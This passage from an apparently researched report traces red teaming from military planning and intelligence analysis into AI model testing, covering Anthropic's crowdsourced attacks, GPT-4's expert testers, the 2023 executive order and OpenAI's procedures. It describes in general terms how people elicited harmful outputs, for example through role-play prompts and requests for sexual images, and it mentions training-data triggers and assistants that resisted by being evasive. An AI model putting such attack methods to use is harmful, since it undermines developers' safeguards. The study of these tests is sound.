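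These techniques also need somebody who knows the subject. The ministry's handbook includes a "quality of information check", in which reviewers go through the sources behind an argument, and it advises that they should know something about the material. The handbook itself contains errors that such a check could have caught. It gives 40 minutes as the British dossier's figure for how quickly Saddam Hussein could deploy chemical weapons, but the dossier's figure was 45. It also names Jordan instead of Syria as the country that joined Egypt in starting the war of October 1973.

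### Four ways of seeing: the Normandy deception

The Leavenworth school designed "four ways of seeing" to help planners understand how two parties misread each other. The group draws a table with four boxes, for how each party sees itself and how it sees the other. The group fills in one box at a time, considering each side's culture, ideology and situation, then compares the boxes for points of agreement, opposition and misunderstanding.

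*Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026), an article in the US Army War College's journal, uses the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944 as an example. The Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main attack at the Pas-de-Calais, well east of the real beaches. From the Allied planners' side, the table might look like this.

| | The Allies | The German command |
|---|---|---|
| As the Allies saw them | Able to make one great landing, in Normandy, but vulnerable if German reserves arrived quickly | Inclined to expect the main attack at the Pas-de-Calais, the shortest crossing |
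| As the Germans saw them | Strong enough for a second landing, with a large army under General Patton waiting opposite Calais | Too thinly spread to defend the whole coast, so they had to save forces for the main attack |

The two boxes in the Allied column differ on how many troops the Allies had. The Germans overestimated the Allied force, and Allied deception planners set out to increase the error. They gave Patton command of the First US Army Group, which was largely fictitious, and supported the story with false radio traffic, visual displays and press reports. The German column shows why the story would work. The Germans already thought Calais was the most likely target, and if they expected a second landing there, they would treat the first as a diversion. They kept strong forces near Calais even after the Normandy landings had begun.

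The ministry uses the same four boxes as part of a longer exercise on winning over people who could help or block a plan. The exercise ends with a sentence naming whom to influence, to what end and by what action. Here that sentence would be "Get the German command to keep its forces near Calais by showing it an army across the Channel."

The boxes are easy to fill with guesses, and the school warned that they need thorough research. In 1944 the Allies could check the German boxes because they were reading German coded messages and controlled Germany's spies in Britain. The school also warned that there are seldom only two parties. Within the German command, Field Marshals Rommel and Rundstedt disagreed about where to keep the armoured reserves, so a careful planner would give each of them a table.

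Oren credits American planners with the deception, although British officers did much of the work. He calls it an example of the technique, but the school designed the table about sixty years later. The case shows that the table can describe a good deception, but not that filling one in would have produced it.

### What happened to the Army's red teams

General William Wallace, who commanded the Army's V Corps in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, said that its opponent was "not exactly the enemy we war-gamed against". He later ran the Army's training command, TRADOC, and wrote in the introduction to its booklet on red teaming that TRADOC's role was to foster the skill throughout the Army. The Leavenworth school began teaching in 2004, according to Oren, though its own handbook gives 2005 as its founding year. By 2012 the Army had red teams in headquarters down to the brigade, a unit of several thousand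 soldiers.

Oren writes that the school lost its funding in October 2021 and that the Army moved the $2.5 million to other priorities. The *Forbes* article he cites dates from October 2020, so it could only have reported the plan to do this. In September 2024 the Army's personnel system listed 235 red team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve, which together had more than 900,000 soldiers. Garri Hendell reported in August 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, that the Army had removed the designated red team positions from its divisions a year after that count.

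Hendell regrets the loss but explains why support faded. Red teams suited the campaigns after 2001, when soldiers faced unfamiliar cultures and enemies who kept changing their methods. The Army then went back to preparing for large conventional battles. In peacetime, a combat unit mostly recruits, trains and proves that it can deploy, tasks with clear end states that leave little to argue about. This is the best argument for giving up the posts, at least in units that are not writing war plans. Hendell also suggests, less flatteringly, that thinking like an enemy is harder than asking Congress for a bigger force. He hopes that the Army's new innovation groups will keep up the habit of challenging received ideas. But he admits that they have mostly worked on equipment, and people looking for a better drone may never question the plan for using it.

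Oren wants trained red team members in divisions, brigades and battalions, and a school to train them. He argues that this would be cheap, because the Army could add the red team qualification to existing jobs, such as those of plans and operations officers. But red teams would lose some independence, since the officers challenging a plan would often be the ones who wrote it. He also notes that the Army's main planning manual mentions red teams 10 times in more than 400 pages, while the Marine Corps' manual mentions them 61 times. These counts suggest that the Army gives the subject little attention, but they don't show that the Marines plan any better.

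Oren also thinks that red teams could have prevented some of the failures in Iraq, and the ministry makes a similar claim about the British decision to go to war. Both claims may be too hopeful. The ministry also writes that officials pressed the intelligence agencies to find evidence of Iraqi weapons, and a red team would have needed the backing of some of those officials.

Oren answers the argument that AI could do the work instead by citing a Marine Corps trial in which ChatGPT played the red team. ChatGPT gave sensible early advice but had no coherent overall strategy. An account of the trial appeared in July 2023, so the trial is very weak evidence about the AI systems available when Oren was writing.

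By contrast, a naval intelligence detachment at the Naval War College is developing the Navy Red Enterprise, an organisation meant to "refine, expand, and institutionalize" the Navy's red teaming and to support the fleet. Oren cites it approvingly, even though it belongs to naval intelligence and he argues that red teams must not remain strictly an intelligence function. An intelligence organisation is well suited to playing the enemy, but it may be too far from the planners to challenge the Navy's own assumptions.

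### What did the red team miss?

The handbooks contain very little on how to tell whether a red team found most of the flaws. The ministry asks the team's leader to review the quality of its work but offers no way to estimate what it missed. The Leavenworth school revised its techniques based on what red teams in the field said had worked, which was sensible, but those teams couldn't report a flaw that nobody noticed. Without such estimates, Oren's argument for restoring the posts has to rely on cases like Normandy and on a retired general's recollection that this kind of analysis helped the 7th Infantry Division in Panama in 1989.

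Ecologists have a method for estimating the size of an animal population they cannot count in full, and a sponsor could adapt it. Two red teams review the same plan without talking to each other. Suppose that the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the plan, the total is

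20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes the teams work independently and every flaw is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws, and two teams of officers from the same school will probably share blind spots. This makes the lists overlap more and the estimate too low, so five is closer to a minimum. A sponsor with only one team could plant known flaws in a draft plan and count how many the team catches, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than real ones.

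## Is there evidence that these methods improve decisions?

There is some evidence, but it is limited, and most of it concerns single techniques used by small groups. Experiments give fair support to the claim that a group makes better plans when someone has to argue against its proposals. They also suggest that a person who sincerely disagrees is more useful than one assigned to disagree. Intelligence agencies widely teach analysis of competing hypotheses, but tests of the method have found little or no gain in accuracy.

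### Devil's advocates in the laboratory

Starting in the 1970s, management researchers compared three ways for a group to choose a strategy. Under consensus, members talk until they agree. Under devil's advocacy, part of the group draws up a plan and the rest criticize it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also draw up a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and then the two sides debate.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of students work on a business strategy problem, with each group using one of the three methods. Groups using either of the two methods that require argument produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups. But people in the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision. This matters in a real organisation, because the people who make a plan usually have to carry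 it out.

To find out where the improvement came from, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. The arguing groups did significantly better than their members' average, and the consensus groups did not.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) later extended the comparison beyond students to fast-advancing middle managers, studied over repeated sessions. Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary of it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical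 inquiry effects*, similarly report that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry had each improved on approaches that simply relied on an expert's plan.

It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry was better at bringing assumptions to light. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse with 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, although the devil's advocacy groups took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company, and dialectical inquiry led to the best long-term position. It also left participants the most satisfied, unlike in earlier experiments.

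In many of these experiments, "better" means that judges rated the work higher, because an invented strategy problem has no correct answer. Judges may well prefer a plan that lists more assumptions, whether or not it would work better.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other people but were all written by the experimenters. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low, and a third either agreed or argued for a high award.

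Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others learned that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from what they believed about the dissenter. When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly gave further reasons for their original view.

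*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. One advocate was known to believe the assigned position, one was known to disbelieve it, and the third's real opinion was unknown. Sincere dissent did better than all three, so even an advocate who believed the argument was less useful when people knew that somebody had assigned it. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

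These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The management researchers mostly compared groups that had a devil's advocate with groups that had no built-in opposition, while Nemeth compared a devil's advocate with someone who really disagreed. An assigned critic may be better than none but still a poor substitute for a real opponent. More worryingly, a group might hear out its official critic, feel that it has done its duty and become surer of a bad plan.

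A sponsor who wants sincere dissent has to choose people who already disagree, as the organisers of Team B did. But Team B was wrong on most of the points that can now be checked. Nemeth thinks that even a mistaken dissenter helps, because breaking a majority's unanimity frees other people to think for themselves. That is a good reason to put a dissenter in the room with the planners, but a weaker one for having a panel write a separate report, because the report's readers get the panel's mistakes without the discussion.

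### AI as the dissenter

An AI model can raise objections so that no one has to contradict a superior. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate with 48 people in 12 groups whose members had unequal power. They studied whether it affected how safe people felt, how freely they gave opinions and how satisfied they were. These outcomes matter, but a group can do well on all three and still make a bad decision.

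A larger experiment, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), used a task that did have a right answer. It assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups, each of which had to pick the best city for an imaginary sporting event. Each member held different facts, so a group could identify the best city only by pooling them. Some groups had an AI model as facilitator, which encouraged members to share information but did not argue against them. Those groups shared more information, but they did not choose the right city significantly more often. The AI models of late 2026 are much stronger and might do better.

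People's impressions are a poor guide to whether such help works. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred AI facilitators mainly because the discussion seemed more inclusive, though neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. People also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator had steered the outcome. A commander relying on an AI devil's advocate would have to watch for both effects.

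### Analysts and the four tribes

Analysis of competing hypotheses, which ranks explanations by how little evidence contradicts them, had some early support. According to a RAND review, a 2000 publication from the US military's intelligence college reported that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments and hardly changed it in the other. In a 2004 test of 24 people, the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among those with no background in intelligence.

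In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in the technique and told them to use it. The other half could work as they liked and took the course after the experiment.

The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a particular language. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. The researchers could therefore calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent.

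| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it shows how well the evidence fits each tribe: about 1.6 for Acanda, 1.5 for Conda, 0.75 for Bango and 0.7 for Dengo. The 12 characteristics barely distinguish Acanda from Conda, so Conda is a much better answer only because it has six times as many people. The technique has no step that accounts for population size.

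Thirty-six percent of the trained analysts chose Conda, compared with 33% of the untrained ones. Random guessing would have given 25%. Only 12% of the trained analysts used the tribes' sizes at all, compared with 52% of the untrained ones.

The training did change how analysts worked. Among trained analysts, 92% identified all 12 pieces of evidence, compared with 68% of untrained analysts, and 60% checked whether their conclusion would still hold if their assumptions changed, compared with 4%. But over a third of the trained analysts reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. All the untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched their earlier judgements.

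Each analyst also gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group. The average error was 26 percentage points with the technique and 21 without it. That is a medium-sized difference by the usual standards (d = 0.43), but with so few people it could easily be chance. The results are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 2 points to a harm of about 11, so they make a large benefit unlikely.

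Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more than the course did. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities as little as possible so that they added up to 100%, the error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts. Some of this improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers about as much. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers.

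### What may be wrong with the technique

The rule for ranking explanations is a likely cause. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support one explanation and a fifth strongly contradicts it. A rival explanation has almost no support, but only one piece of evidence mildly contradicts it. The technique ranks the rival higher because it considers only the contradicting evidence.

The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that science advances by refuting theories. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But an intelligence question is usually about a particular case, such as whether the Soviets had a working submarine detector, and a single report seldom settles it, so the evidence in favour matters too.

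Most of the trained analysts seem to have sensed this, since only five of the 25 followed the rule and 19 counted evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore tested the technique as people use it after a short course, and analysts who followed every step might have performed differently. Dhami and colleagues also note that the instructions don't define what makes evidence "consistent" with an explanation, so each analyst has to decide.

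The technique may also be meant to correct a problem that many analysts do not have. Researchers gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets similar problems without training them in the technique. About 66% weighed the evidence for and against each explanation, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. The nine who relied only on contradicting evidence, as the technique requires, were the least likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. That result counts against teaching the rule, but nine people are too few to prove much.

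The layout of the table may also matter. In a related experiment with 161 students and staff at a British university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the explanations were in rows than when they were in columns, where the technique puts them.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and concluded that the technique had little or no overall benefit for judgement and might harm it, although parts of it might help. David Mandel of Canada's defence research agency co-wrote both this review and the British experiment, so the two are not fully independent.

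A fair objection to the tribe problem is that real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, acknowledge that earlier tests assumed perfectly accurate numbers. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible but not certain, since a table might be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember at once.

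### Accuracy or a wider view

American law has required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques since 2004. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), found that none of the agencies studied routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. About a third of 80 analysts surveyed at one agency said they never used the techniques.

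The RAND researchers did a small review of their own, reading 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, and these generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper built around several scenarios will discuss more outcomes than other papers do. The analysts also chose when to use a technique, and may have done so because the subject was already uncertain. The researchers presented the review as a pilot for a larger study, but the intelligence agencies did not fund one.

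In one of the papers, a Team A argued against a Team B. The RAND researchers thought this format let each side develop its case fully, but they noted that the paper did not say whether the analysts really disagreed. Nemeth's experiments suggest that the value of the exercise would depend partly on whether they did.

Defenders of the techniques say accuracy is the wrong test. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson calls them "thinking tools" whose main value is to make reasoning clearer and easier to check. Artner and colleagues compare an analyst to a football scout, who helps a coach beat the other team but does not have to predict the score. Two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders answer that agencies use scenarios to prepare officials for several possible futures,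 not to predict which one will happen.

If a red team warns of a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening, the commander may be right to prepare for it. But if the team is scored on picking the most likely outcome, the warning would earn no credit.

But the defenders' claims can be tested too, and the results so far are mixed. In experiments with 27 junior engineers, those using analysis of competing hypotheses did not consistently come up with more explanations than those using other techniques. The British analysts who drew up a table often did not follow it, so the table could have misled a reader about how they reached their conclusions. However, the researchers could notice this mismatch only because the analysts had drawn up tables, and this is the kind of checking Gustafson has in mind.

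A longer list of possible outcomes is more likely to include the one that happens, but it is less useful to an official deciding what to prepare for. Someone who knows the subject has to choose which possibilities deserve attention. In *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, Mattis (2016) complains that improving analysts' methods had become an industry living off the intelligence services.

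### Why famous cases cannot settle it

None of the experiments described here tested a standing red team, a break-in, a free-play war game or the value of top cover. Defenders of these practices mostly cite individual cases. Gustafson does the same for structured techniques, suggesting that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021, and that rigorous structure may explain why American and British analysts predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

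Both explanations are possible, but the law required the American agencies to use structured techniques in both years. The fall of Kabul was also harder to predict than Russia's invasion, because it depended on how soon Afghan soldiers would stop fighting, whereas satellites could photograph the army Russia was massing.

The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 100 commanders each have a plan, half of the plans are badly flawed, and red teams warn against all of them. Fifty commanders, at random, ignore the warning. About 25 of them have flawed plans and meet disaster, and historians later write about the red teams that predicted it. The other 25 or so succeed, and everyone forgets the warnings. Historians then have about 25 striking cases in favour of red teams that could not tell a good plan from a bad one.

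When commanders change their plans in response to a red team's warning, nobody finds out which of the original plans would have failed, so a prevented disaster looks the same as a false alarm. This may be why so many of the famous stories about red teaming, including the Sigma games and the airport tests before September 2001, are about warnings that people in charge ignored. Those are the cases in which events can seem to prove the red team right.

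Comparing organisations with and without red teams is not much better, because a commander who asks for a red team may already be more open to criticism and might have made better plans without one.

The US Army could have run a fairer test by randomly choosing which brigades got red team positions. It could then have sent all the brigades to fight the opposing force at the National Training Center, with controllers who did not know which brigades had a red team. Every brigade would have faced the opposing force's home advantage, so it would not have biased the comparison.

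## How did red teaming reach AI testing?

Red teaming passed from the armed forces to AI largely through computer security. Specialists who broke into networks with the owner's permission called themselves red teams, or "tiger teams". According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the NSA pioneered such teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems. It later supplied the attackers for Eligible Receiver 97. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also thinks AI developers took the term from cybersecurity.

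The main documents on AI red teaming, published between 2018 and 2024, leave little doubt that AI testing borrowed the term. There is less evidence that it also borrowed methods, and most of that evidence points to computer security as the source. Citations may not show all of the borrowing, because people can bring methods from one field to another without citing anything.

### The 2018 report and its questions

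In February 2017, specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. In the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues advised AI researchers to adopt good practices from fields with more experience of misuse, such as computer security. They gave red teaming as their example of a practice clearly worth adopting.

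In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues call red teaming a common tool in "cybersecurity and military practice", but the notes to that passage cite no military manual. Their proposed model is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They wanted similar exercises with more kinds of attack, including ones that trick people instead of software. The contest connects their proposal to the military, but not to war games or the Army's red team school.

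The appendix also left some questions open:

- what the history of red team exercises could teach
- whether red teams could find most serious vulnerabilities, or whether there were too many ways to attack
- who should run the exercises, and what would give them a reason to
- what skills an attacker needs, and how many people have them
- how to get organisations to act on the lessons and share them without helping attackers.

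The Defense Science Board had published a good deal on the first question fifteen years earlier, and the Army had been revising its handbooks ever since.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, helped write the 2018 report and later co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 study of red teaming. Amanda Askell, who had attended the Oxford workshop, also co-wrote the 2022 study. These three moved among AI companies and research institutes, so their careers are not evidence that anyone brought a military red team's methods into an AI company. But two people from the security company Endgame and two from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, also helped write the 2018 report, so some knowledge may have passed in conversation.

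*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), whose first two authors were also Brundage and Avin, gave AI developers a definition of red teaming that they later reused. It again used computer security as its example, and it warned that existing approaches were insufficient for AI and that few AI developers knew much about threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

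### Anthropic's paid attackers

Anthropic's first large red-teaming effort relied on ordinary people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 Americans, most of them through a website for small paid tasks. They talked with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn the assistant offered two replies, and the attacker picked the more harmful one. After each conversation, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attacks.

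The researchers trained a separate model on the attackers' choices to score how harmless a reply was, then used its scores to make some of the assistants safer. They compared four types of assistant, each in three sizes, and assigned attackers to them at random without telling them which type they were attacking. By the harmlessness scores, larger versions of the assistants trained to maximise those scores were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend. The assistants that resisted best generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful, but they often resisted by being evasive.

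A company can easily run many copies of a model, so AI tests can allow cleaner comparisons than most military exercises have. A navy, for example, cannot fight the same battle thousands of times with randomly chosen opponents.

Deciding which attacks had worked was harder. When the attackers and three reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. In Millennium Challenge, the naval expert and the controllers similarly could not agree on which ships had sunk.

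The attacks were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of them. Attackers were paid per task, so some reused a template, such as asking for an insult about one group after another. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff got harmful replies by asking an assistant to play a malicious character, a kind of attack missing from the published data. This suggests that a crowd without special expertise is unlikely to find most serious vulnerabilities, which was the question raised in 2018.

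Ganguli and colleagues drew on earlier attempts to break language software and on the 2020 report. They also interviewed people who had worked in Trust & Safety, the departments at technology companies that deal with harmful content. The interviews were mainly about protecting the attackers from distress. None of the paper's 61 references is a military or intelligence source on red teaming.

A missing citation is usually weak evidence that a source went unused, since people often use ideas without saying where they got them. It is stronger here because the researchers said they had reviewed the literature on red teaming AI systems and were still often unsure how to proceed. They asked who should do the red teaming, what to tell the team about the model, and what counts as success. The Defense Science Board had discussed how to choose people and control access at length in 2003, so the researchers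 had probably not used its work.

### Experts and GPT-4

OpenAI relied more on specialists. In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for problems before the model's release in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. They tested an early version with few safeguards, then later versions as OpenAI added more. When asked where to buy unlicensed guns, the early version suggested websites, while the released version refused to help.

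OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that many were highly educated, which probably influenced the risks they noticed. American officers playing an Asian enemy had a similar problem.

OpenAI's report defines red teaming in exactly the same words as the 2020 report. In a footnote, though, OpenAI conceded that the term could confuse readers and give "false assurances". It said it was working to adopt clearer terminology, but was keeping "red team" for simplicity and because its collaborators already used it. The clearer terminology did not catch on, and OpenAI was still using the old term in 2024.

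### The American definition and its withdrawal

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an order on AI that defined "AI red-teaming" for the US government. The definition, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), closely resembles the one from 2020.

| | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020 | Executive Order 14110, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tests | "a plan, organization, or technical system" | "an AI system" |
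| What it looks for | "flaws and vulnerabilities" | "flaws and vulnerabilities", such as harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour and risks of misuse |
| Who does it | Often dedicated red teams | Most often dedicated red teams |
| How it works | With "an attacker's mindset and methods" | With "adversarial methods" |
| Role of the developers | Not mentioned | They often collaborate |

The order's drafters probably worked from the 2020 report or from something that quoted it, as an OpenAI document had seven months earlier. The order doesn't name a source, so the resemblance is the only evidence.

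The most important change is that the order's definition leaves out plans and organisations. Under the 2020 wording, a red team could challenge a company's plan to release a model, but under the order's wording it tests the model or the product built around it. Working with developers is a smaller departure from military practice, since the Defense Science Board also wanted red and blue teams to interact closely.

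Security specialists objected that the order's definition was too loose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that traditional definitions centre on imitating an attack, while the order covered structured testing that need not be adversarial.

CSET complained instead that AI red teaming in practice was too narrow. Its main example was a public competition that the White House co-hosted at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to type requests meant to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET noted that some experts saw this as closer to stress testing than to a security red team, which tries to break in as a real attacker would.

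An attacker might steal the model, or tamper with its training data so that a particular word triggers bad behaviour. Testers cannot find out whether a company could stop a theft by typing requests into a chatbot. CSET credited Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA with describing broader tests, some of which covered such attacks. NVIDIA also used tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. These are much closer to a war game than anything at DEF CON.

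The two complaints are compatible. If the definition covers nearly any structured test, a company can meet it with a small test. CSET warned regulators about this, because a model that has passed something called red teaming may still be neither safe nor secure.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. The definition lost its official standing but stayed in use, and later that year Majumdar and colleagues gave a working definition in nearly the same terms. The Record reported in *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* that a new order in June 2026 provided for voluntary government testing within 30 days of a model's release. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial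 Intelligence*.

### How OpenAI organises an outside test

By late 2024 OpenAI had used outside red teams for more than two years, beginning with its image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. OpenAI's staff usually draw up the first list of subjects to test, because they know what the model is likely to do well, and the outside experts can then add to the list. For each subject, the team ideally starts by asking who might cause harm, to whom and how.

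OpenAI then chooses which version of the model to give testers. A version without safeguards can reveal abilities early, but it is harder to use, and its faults may be gone by the time the product is ready. A nearly finished version allows a better test of the safeguards. Only the released product has all the protections, including monitoring of users, but by then the public can use it too. The Defense Science Board had also treated access as something for the sponsor to adjust, though Ahmad and colleagues seem to have reached the idea independently.

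Testers exploring a new risk get open-ended instructions, while others work through fixed subjects. Testers usually record each request, the model's reply and how serious they think the problem is. OpenAI checks these records against its policies and decides whether to change the model, the policy or neither.

The last step is to turn what people found into an automatic test. Outside testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found ways to make it produce sexual images, self-harm imagery and pictures likely to mislead. OpenAI took some of their requests as a starting point and had GPT-4 write many more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that writes DALL-E 3's prompts had refused the bad requests or rewritten them enough. OpenAI could repeat this test on later versions with little effort.

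An unexpected finding can also lead to a new test. People trying GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI developed protections and a way to detect when the model used an unapproved voice. A fixed list of questions would probably have missed this problem, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a test for it.

### What the documents borrowed

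None of these documents bases its method on a military or intelligence source about red teaming.

| Document | Where its account of red teaming comes from | Military or intelligence source on red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Computer security, with a mention of military practice | None in the notes to the passage |
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Tests of language software, Trust & Safety work and the 2020 report | None in 61 references |
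| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023 | The 2020 report's definition | None for the definition |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Wording close to the 2020 report's | None for the definition |
| Ahmad and colleagues, 2024 | The order's definition and OpenAI's own experience | None in 47 references |

Ahmad and colleagues compare their work with other fields, but they cite a National Research Council book on risk assessment for the comparison. Some of their methods, such as bringing in outsiders and deciding how much to tell them, resemble military ones. Anyone who wants outside criticism of a secret product has to make these choices, so the resemblance alone does not show that the methods came from the military.

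### Did AI testing lose the point?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies took the name of a critical-thinking exercise and applied it to searching for flaws in models. In their view, a red team should ask what people did or didn't do that could lead to failure in real use. It should include lawyers, managers and subject experts as well as engineers, and start work before anyone builds anything.

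"Red Teaming AI Red Teaming" divides the work into micro-level red teaming, which tests the model, and macro-level red teaming, which covers seven stages from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who wants the project and why, and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it would ask how people might come to rely on the system too much. Testing a finished model comes too late for some of these questions. For example, the outside experts who tested GPT-4 started after the model had finished training, so they could influence its safeguards but not the decision to build it. The Defense Science Board had made a similar complaint about sponsors who called in a red team after spending the money.

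Their history is less convincing. They call critical thinking the original purpose of red teaming, but that fits the Army school at Fort Leavenworth, founded around 2004, much better than what came before. Earlier teams looked for flaws in things that already existed. Opposing forces in the Mojave Desert fought real units, the Navy's Red Cell broke into working bases, and the NSA's team attacked networks in use. AI companies therefore adopted this old kind of red teaming and mostly left out another, which challenges plans.

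Majumdar and colleagues also write that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had been in the military or cybersecurity. That may be true of the field as a whole, but by then Anthropic had published its study, and Ethan Perez and colleagues had used one language model to attack another.

There is also a good case for the narrower method. A company that changes its model every few weeks has to run the same test on the old and new versions to know whether the new one is worse. The 2023 order asked for "repeatable, and standardized evaluations" for similar reasons. A discussion among lawyers and engineers can't be repeated in this way. A harmful reply is also easy to act on, since an engineer can reproduce it, try a fix and check whether the fix worked. Majumdar and colleagues concede part of this, accepting that much of what AI companies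 call red teaming could be structured and automated.

The narrow method works well for deciding whether a safeguard has improved. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision also depends on who will use the model, what the company can monitor and how quickly the company could withdraw it. A company could have a separate group challenge the release decision, much as an Army red team challenges a commander's plan. The group would need the test results but would not have to write any prompts.

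## How independent are the people who test AI models?

A group that challenges a company's release decision is of limited use if it answers to the executives who want the release. AI companies often call their outside testers independent, but testers can be independent in one way and not in another. For example, Team B was free to attack the CIA's record, but its organisers had picked members who already held one view. The label "independent" is less informative than knowing who chooses the testers, who pays them, who grants access and for how long, who sets the scope, who may publish, and who can stop a release.

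The table shows the answers to these questions for four arrangements as of late 2026. The second arrangement includes experts hired for a single test and standing organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour.

| Question | Company team | Hired experts and outside evaluators | Government institutes | Uninvited testers |
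|---|---|---|---|---|
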